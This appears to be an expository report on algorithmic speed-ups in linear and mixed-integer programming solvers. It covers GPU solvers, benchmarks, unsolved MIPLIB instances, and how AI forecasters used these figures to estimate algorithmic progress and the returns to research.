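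On ordinary LPs the same program was still slower than the commercial solver COPT running on a desktop processor. Lu and colleagues tested both on the LP relaxations of 383 MIPLIB instances. At a relative error of 10⁻⁸, COPT took 3.1 seconds on average and the GPU program 18.5. At a looser relative error of 10⁻⁴, the GPU program took 5.4 seconds.

The software then improved quickly. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025), in *cuPDLPx*, compared three generations of it on one type of GPU. The original cuPDLP dates from 2023 and is written in the programming language Julia, while the other two are written in C. The average times in seconds, after preprocessing, were:

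| Test set | Relative error | cuPDLP | cuPDLP-C | cuPDLPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 383 MIPLIB relaxations | 10⁻⁴ | 6.75 | 2.95 | 2.19 |
| 383 MIPLIB relaxations | 10⁻⁸ | 22.42 | 11.96 | 6.28 |
| 49 LPs from Mittelmann's benchmark | 10⁻⁴ | 48.76 | 19.32 | 7.09 |
| 49 LPs from Mittelmann's benchmark | 10⁻⁸ | 187.22 | 103.82 | 33.70 |

The newest version is about 3 to 7 times faster than the original on the same hardware, after roughly two years of development. LP algorithms as a whole took two decades to become 9 times faster. But a young method has easier improvements left to make, and the newest version is only 1.3 to 3.1 times faster than cuPDLP-C.

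Commercial developers took up the idea. Gurobi's developers explained in 2023 why GPUs were a poor fit for their solver, but by 2025 Gurobi had a GPU option. In tests by Lu and colleagues, it took 3.7 seconds on the MIPLIB relaxations at the looser tolerance. FICO added the method to version 9.8 of Xpress and advertises speed-ups of up to 50 times on large LPs, though this is the vendor's own figure for the best case, not the average.

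In January 2026, NVIDIA's GPU solver cuOpt ranked first on one of Mittelmann's LP benchmarks, according to *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*. Two versions of COPT followed, taking 1.15 and 1.46 times as long on average. The slower version solved all 65 problems, while cuOpt solved 97%. This benchmark does not require a corner solution, which suits the GPU methods.

Newer hardware could still make large LPs faster to solve, but only with a different algorithm. This speed-up therefore doesn't divide naturally into separate hardware and algorithm factors like those in the study.

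MILP solvers benefit less directly, because branch and bound relies on restarting simplex from an earlier solution. One answer is to have the GPU solve many related LPs at once. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) compares this with a simplex code on 28 processor cores. The GPU was 1,252 times faster on one MIPLIB instance, about 15 times faster on another, and slower on two. These results cover only one step of the search, so the effect on total solve time is bound to be smaller.

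GPU solvers can also search for good plans without proving them optimal. In *expanding the focus introducing the mipfeas benchmark* (2026), by GAMS, which sells modelling software, cuOpt's average score on this task improved from 0.0651 to 0.0383 (lower is better) between two rounds of testing. However, the second round used both newer software and a newer GPU, and GAMS did not separate their effects.

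### MILP solvers since 2020

Independent figures for the leading commercial MILP solvers have become scarce. Mittelmann, in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, recounts that IBM and FICO had him remove the results for CPLEX and Xpress after a dispute in 2018 over Gurobi's conduct at a conference. Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, and MindOpt withdrew that December. CPLEX, Xpress and Gurobi, the three solvers in the study's new MILP group, are therefore all missing from the field's best-known public comparison. Huang and colleagues report that three Chinese solvers, COPT, OptVerse and TAYLOR, now lead its MIPLIB 2017 ranking. Because the former leaders are absent, the ranking does not show how much the best performance has changed since 2020.

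FICO says that Xpress has become up to 5.7 times faster on MILPs since 2020. At the study's rate of 22% a year, the average gain would be 2.7 times after five years and 3.3 times after six, but FICO's figure is again a vendor's maximum rather than an average. Its most recent year-on-year gain is 14% overall and 24% on models that take at least 100 seconds.

The developers of SCIP, an open-source solver from the institute in Berlin where Koch works, publish more detail about their own tests:

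| Comparison | Instances solved | Average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP 7.0 to 8.0 | 1,445 to 1,478 of 1,708 | 271 to 231 seconds | 17% |
| SCIP 8.0 to 9.0 | 618 to 637 of 785 | 439 to 434 seconds | 1% |

The first row comes from *Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2023) and the second from *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024). Multiplying the two gives a speed-up of about 19% over roughly four years, or 4 to 5% a year. The test sets differ, so this is a rough estimate. The second comparison also understates the algorithmic improvements, because version 9.0 includes many bug fixes that slowed the solver. On instances that took at least 1,000 seconds, version 9.0 was 6% faster.

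This is far below 22% a year, but SCIP is one academic solver, and the study measured the best of several commercial ones. SCIP's progress is consistent with diminishing returns but does not prove that the whole field has slowed.

MIPLIB's records show that the range of solvable problems has continued to grow. An instance in the library is "easy" if a solver can finish it within about an hour, and "hard" if it has been solved but took more effort. On 17 April 2024, MIPLIB's maintainers moved 30 of its roughly one thousand instances from hard to easy. According to MIPLIB's list of changes, one of them was splice1k1, which Koch et al. had excluded because no new solver could finish it in six hours. Faster computers may explain some of these changes.

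### The instances from 2003 that remained unsolved

Koch and colleagues listed five MIPLIB 2003 instances as unsolved despite substantial effort: dano3mip, liu, momentum3, protfold and t1717. They seem to have included protfold by mistake. It was solved in November 2006, according to MIPLIB's page for the 2003 edition, and it is not on the study's list of instances that the new solvers could not finish in six hours.

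For the other four, people have found better solutions since the library's 2017 edition, but MIPLIB's list of changes, which runs to 2024, records no proof that any of them is optimal.

The instance dano3mip models the design of a telecommunications network and has only 552 yes-or-no variables. MIPLIB's page *instance details dano3mip* still listed it as open in June 2026. Michael Winkler found the best known solution, with an objective value of 664.0, in July 2022 by running Gurobi from the previous record of 665.6. The LP relaxation gives a lower bound of 576.2, so a solver has to close a 13% gap through cutting planes and branching.

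The instance t1717 comes from a transport service for disabled people in Berlin. It has 73,885 yes-or-no variables, according to MIPLIB's page *instance details t1717*. In 2019 the best known solution had an objective value of 180,966. Researchers later ran ParaSCIP on the instance with 103,680 cores, and in January 2021 one of them, Yuji Shinano, thought they had a chance of solving it. By 2024 the best known value had fallen to 158,260, about 13% less than in 2019, but no one had proved that a lower value was impossible.

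## How AI forecasters have used the study

To predict how fast AI will improve, forecasters need to estimate how quickly better algorithms can replace additional computing power. AI research long provided little evidence for this, because researchers mostly reported progress as gains in accuracy. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) points out that such gains are hard to compare, since going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. Progress in solvers is easier to measure because the task stays the same and old and new versions can run on the same computer.

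Grace (2013) had another reason to study older kinds of software in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. If the smartest minds are one day software, they may improve as fast as their algorithms do, so past algorithmic progress is a guide to how fast they would improve. She collected data on logic solvers, chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. In many of these areas, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware had. Some MILP solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year, according to Bixby's tests of CPLEX.

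Grace warned that people notice MILP partly because it has improved so much. Her data on SAT solvers, which work on logical formulas, suggest how large this selection effect can be. SAT solvers improved by only 5% to 15% a year in regular competitions, but retrospective surveys, which chose their problems after the fact, showed much faster progress.

### A doubling every 13 months

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much computation it took to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. By 2019 this had fallen by a factor of 44, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. For comparison, they cited MILP solvers, whose speed had doubled every 13 months for 21 years. They thought there might be an "algorithmic Moore's Law" for optimization problems that attract a lot of investment.

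Over 20 years, a doubling every 13 months multiplies speed by about 360,000. Koch et al. found a factor of 50. The main measurements of MILP algorithms compare as follows:

| Measurement | Period | Speed-up | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, gains between successive versions multiplied | 1991–2012 | about 470,000 | 13 months |
| Lodi, oldest and newest CPLEX compared directly | 1991–2007 | 67.9 | 2.6 years |
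| Achterberg and Wunderling, CPLEX compared directly | 2002–2012 | 4.71 | 4.5 years |
| Koch et al., best old and best new solver compared directly | 2001–2020 | 50 | 3.5 years |

Most of the gap comes from the method, since Bixby and Lodi got very different rates from the same versions of CPLEX with the same time limit. At Lodi's rate, solvers would become about 195 times faster in 20 years. When Koch and colleagues included unfinished runs, counting each as taking the full time limit, they got a speed-up of 37 times with a one-hour limit and 335 times with a 24-hour limit. Lodi's limit of 30,000 seconds (about 8.3 hours) lies between the two, so the old and new evidence roughly agree when the methods match.

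The 13-month trend makes sense only as a product of average gains between versions, which is how Bixby described it. Hernandez and Brown instead describe it as based on the total time that each version spent on all the problems. That can't be right, because in Lodi's test of 1,852 models, the newest CPLEX failed to solve about a third and spent the full 30,000 seconds on each of those. Even if the oldest version had failed on every model, its total time would have been only about three times the newest version's.

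The period also matters, because Bixby's two largest jumps both came before 2001. But it can't be the main explanation, because his method gives even faster progress later. The gains that Gurobi's developers measured between 2009 and 2012 imply a doubling about every nine months.

The effects of the other differences are less certain. Bixby's series starts with the first version of CPLEX that could handle MILPs, and a new program usually has easy improvements left. Koch et al. started with mature programs and took the better of two on each instance, which gives the new solvers a stronger baseline to beat. Bixby also used a private library of models, while Koch et al. used public ones that every vendor can use to tune its solver. Nobody has run both test sets through the same solvers, so the size of these effects is unknown.

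Hernandez and Brown mention that Bixby headed Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. They also say they knew of no related field with faster measured progress. They argue that the time limit makes the estimate conservative, though multiplying the gains may have inflated it.

They also call MILP "a subset of linear programming", under a heading about gains in linear programming. LP is actually a subset of MILP, since an LP is a MILP without whole-number variables. Koch et al. found that LP algorithms doubled in speed every 6.3 years, but a forecaster who took the heading literally would expect them to double every 13 months.

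### Does hardware drive both kinds of progress?

*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay by Matthew Barnett for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argues that algorithms have mattered about as much as computing power in several fields, including MILP, SAT solving and chess. It cites Koch et al. in support. The study's results fit this claim when speed-ups are compared on a logarithmic scale, where two doublings count twice as much as one. On that scale, algorithms account for 57% of the total speed-up for MILPs and 42% for LPs.

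Barnett finds it odd that two seemingly separate kinds of progress should move at similar rates, and considers three sources of better algorithms:

1. Researchers have theoretical insights that they can use straight away.
2. Researchers have ideas that work only on fast enough computers, so the ideas have to wait for the hardware.
3. Researchers find better algorithms by trial and error, and faster computers let them try more.

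Only the second and third explanations give a reason for hardware and algorithms to improve at matching rates, because in both, faster hardware leads to better algorithms. Barnett therefore tentatively infers that computing power may be the main cause of both kinds of progress. If so, a slowdown in hardware would eventually slow algorithmic progress as well.

In the SAT experiment by Fichte and colleagues, better algorithms helped much more on the new computer than on the old one, as one would expect if some of the new ideas needed newer hardware. Trial and error clearly matters in computer chess. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes to the program by having versions play each other on a large network of computers. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found that the number of these tests helps predict how fast the program improves. However, developers may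 also run more tests because they have more ideas to try.

The recent history of MILP solvers fits less well. Koch and colleagues observe that hardware and algorithms now work against each other to some extent. Most new algorithms shrink the search tree, while new processors mainly offer more threads, which help most when there are many nodes to process. Solvers also kept improving after single-core progress had slowed. Hardware could be affecting solvers after a long delay, but comparing only two dates can't show that.

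The rates of algorithmic and hardware progress also match only loosely. Over the study's two decades, LP algorithms produced less than half as large a speed-up as hardware did, and MILP algorithms produced two and a half times the hardware speed-up. As Grace warned, fields get into such lists because someone has noticed their progress, so a few similar rates may not need a common cause to explain them.

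A separate objection is that solver progress may not be general. No known algorithm solves every MILP quickly, and solvers get faster largely by exploiting patterns in particular kinds of problem. Koch and colleagues confirm that most new methods either use a special structure or fix a weakness on one class of instances. For example, a method for networks that carry several kinds of goods doesn't help with problems that lack such a network. By contrast, Hernandez and Brown attribute most of the gains in image recognition to techniques that are fairly independent of the task, such as normalizing the signals inside a neural network.

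The objection weakens the analogy with AI more than it weakens the factor of 50. Companies want to solve problems that have structure, and a collection of narrow improvements can speed up much of what they do. But a forecaster may want to know how fast a general method improves, and that speed-up doesn't measure it. Barnett makes the same point about AI, arguing that progress on one narrow task will tend to overstate general progress because some of the improvements help only with that task.

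The measured rate also depends on the size of the problem. If an old method takes *n*² steps and a new one takes *n* log₂ *n*, the old one takes about 100 times as many steps at *n* = 1,000 and about 50,000 times as many at *n* = 1,000,000. Any single speed-up figure for an algorithm is therefore an average over some choice of problems.

### The comparison with language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) plots the study's doubling times next to those of other fields. It estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of about a billion over 20 years.

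They could not retrain every old model on equal terms, so they inferred the rate statistically. They started from a formula for the loss *L*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and text, by a percentage that compounds every year. They estimated this rate by fitting the formula to about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023.

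Summarizing earlier work, Ho and colleagues write that algorithmic progress often amounts to doubling the available computing power "every 1-2 years", although rates vary a lot between fields. This is faster than anything Koch et al. found for algorithms alone. The study's doubling time for MILPs falls to two years only when faster hardware is included. Over two decades, a doubling every one to two years compounds to a factor of between a thousand and a million.

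The two estimates also measure different things. Koch et al. timed how long a finished program takes to solve a problem and prove the answer optimal, while Ho and colleagues estimated how much compute it takes to train a model. A new training method can reduce that compute without changing how much the model needs to run.

The language-model estimate shares a weakness with Bixby's series, which is that the total gain was not measured directly. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies a gain of about 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues found no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They caution that some innovations help only large models and that others stop helping as models grow. Koch et al. avoided this problem by running old and new solvers on the same instances.

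### Estimating the returns to research

The most ambitious use of the study concerns whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate by itself. Erdil and colleagues approach this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *A*^(−β) *I*^λ

*A* is the efficiency of the technology, *I* is the research effort at a given time, and *θ* is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent *λ* describes how much faster progress gets when more people work on it. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. A lower *λ* means that they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how much harder improvements become to find as the technology gets better.

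The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side must be too. That requires β times the growth rate of *A* to equal λ times the growth rate of *I*, and *r* is then simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. In other words, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. (With steady growth, yearly and cumulative effort double at the same pace.)

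Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why the value 1 matters. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software and the number of computers stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the research it can do. Research effort *I* becomes proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β).

If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so that *r* is 2, the growth rate doubles every time efficiency quadruples. Progress keeps accelerating, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite after a finite time. If β is 2 instead, so that *r* is 0.5, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles, and progress slows down. The model assumes that research needs only thinking. If researchers also need large experiments, and better software does not make these much cheaper, then acceleration is less likely than the model suggests.

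Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for LP solvers from the study's 9-fold speed-up. They measured effort by counting authors with papers on linear programming in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. Dividing the growth rate of solver speed by that of the number of authors gives 1.51, which they call the naive estimate. This implies that the number of authors grew by a factor of about 4.3 over 20 years, since ln 9 / ln 4.3 is about 1.51.

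They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it with the data. Its median for LPs is 1.08, with a 90% interval from 0.245 to 3.095. They did the same for three other fields:

| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Naive *r* | Median *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (sample efficiency) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
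| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| LP solvers | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Fast progress does not imply a high *r*. Efficiency doubled about eight times as fast in computer vision as in linear programming, but the naive values of *r* are nearly the same because research effort also grew much faster in computer vision. These values imply that the number of authors rose by about 90% a year in computer vision and 7.5% a year in linear programming.

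Replacing the LP factor with the study's MILP factor of 50, while keeping the same growth in authors, raises the naive estimate to ln 50 / ln 4.3, or about 2.7. This is far above the threshold, whereas the LP estimate is only slightly above it. The 2.7 figure is only an illustration, because the number of researchers working on MILPs may have grown at a different rate.

Naive values, calculated by dividing growth rates, can also be badly wrong. Erdil and colleagues had more than 250 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and daily data on its testing. The naive value was 2.4, while a model fitted to the full series gave 0.83. An error of the same size would reduce the MILP value to about 0.9.

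The estimate for LP solvers uses only one measurement, the average growth rate over two decades. The Bayesian method's prior for *r* had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. The measurement made that interval much narrower but moved the median only to 1.08, which is weak evidence that *r* is above 1.

One measurement also can't show whether the equation fits at all. Even with 66 data points on US productivity, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that their measure of research effort had no effect. They also date the LP speed-up to 1998–2018, although Koch et al. cover about 2001 to 2020, so the author count may be for slightly the wrong years.

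Effort is especially hard to measure for solvers because a count of authors misses much of the unpublished work that goes into commercial programs. This would not matter if company research had grown at the same rate as academic publishing. But if total effort had grown ninefold, the naive *r* would be 1, and if it had only doubled, *r* would be about 3.2. Erdil and colleagues warn in general that the wrong measure of effort undermines such estimates, but they do not correct for company research on LPs.

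The evidence for the SAT estimate is even weaker. Its two-year doubling time is an inference, not a measured speed-up. Erdil and colleagues combined the traditional two-year doubling time of Moore's law and Fichte and colleagues' finding that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate than to any of these four because the chess data are better. It concludes that software alone could produce accelerating progress, but that the evidence for this is not strong. One of its reasons, which Barnett also gives, is that if better algorithms depend on better hardware, software may not be able to accelerate for long on a fixed stock of computers.

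Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the LP estimate in 2025 in their work on whether automated AI research would lead to such an acceleration. They report it as 1.1 but give it less weight than the estimate for image recognition. This is reasonable, because image recognition is a branch of AI and its estimate has a narrower interval. However, the image recognition data measure the compute needed to train a system, while the feedback loop depends on how much research a system can do once it is running. The solver data measure running time, so they are the closer match in that respect.
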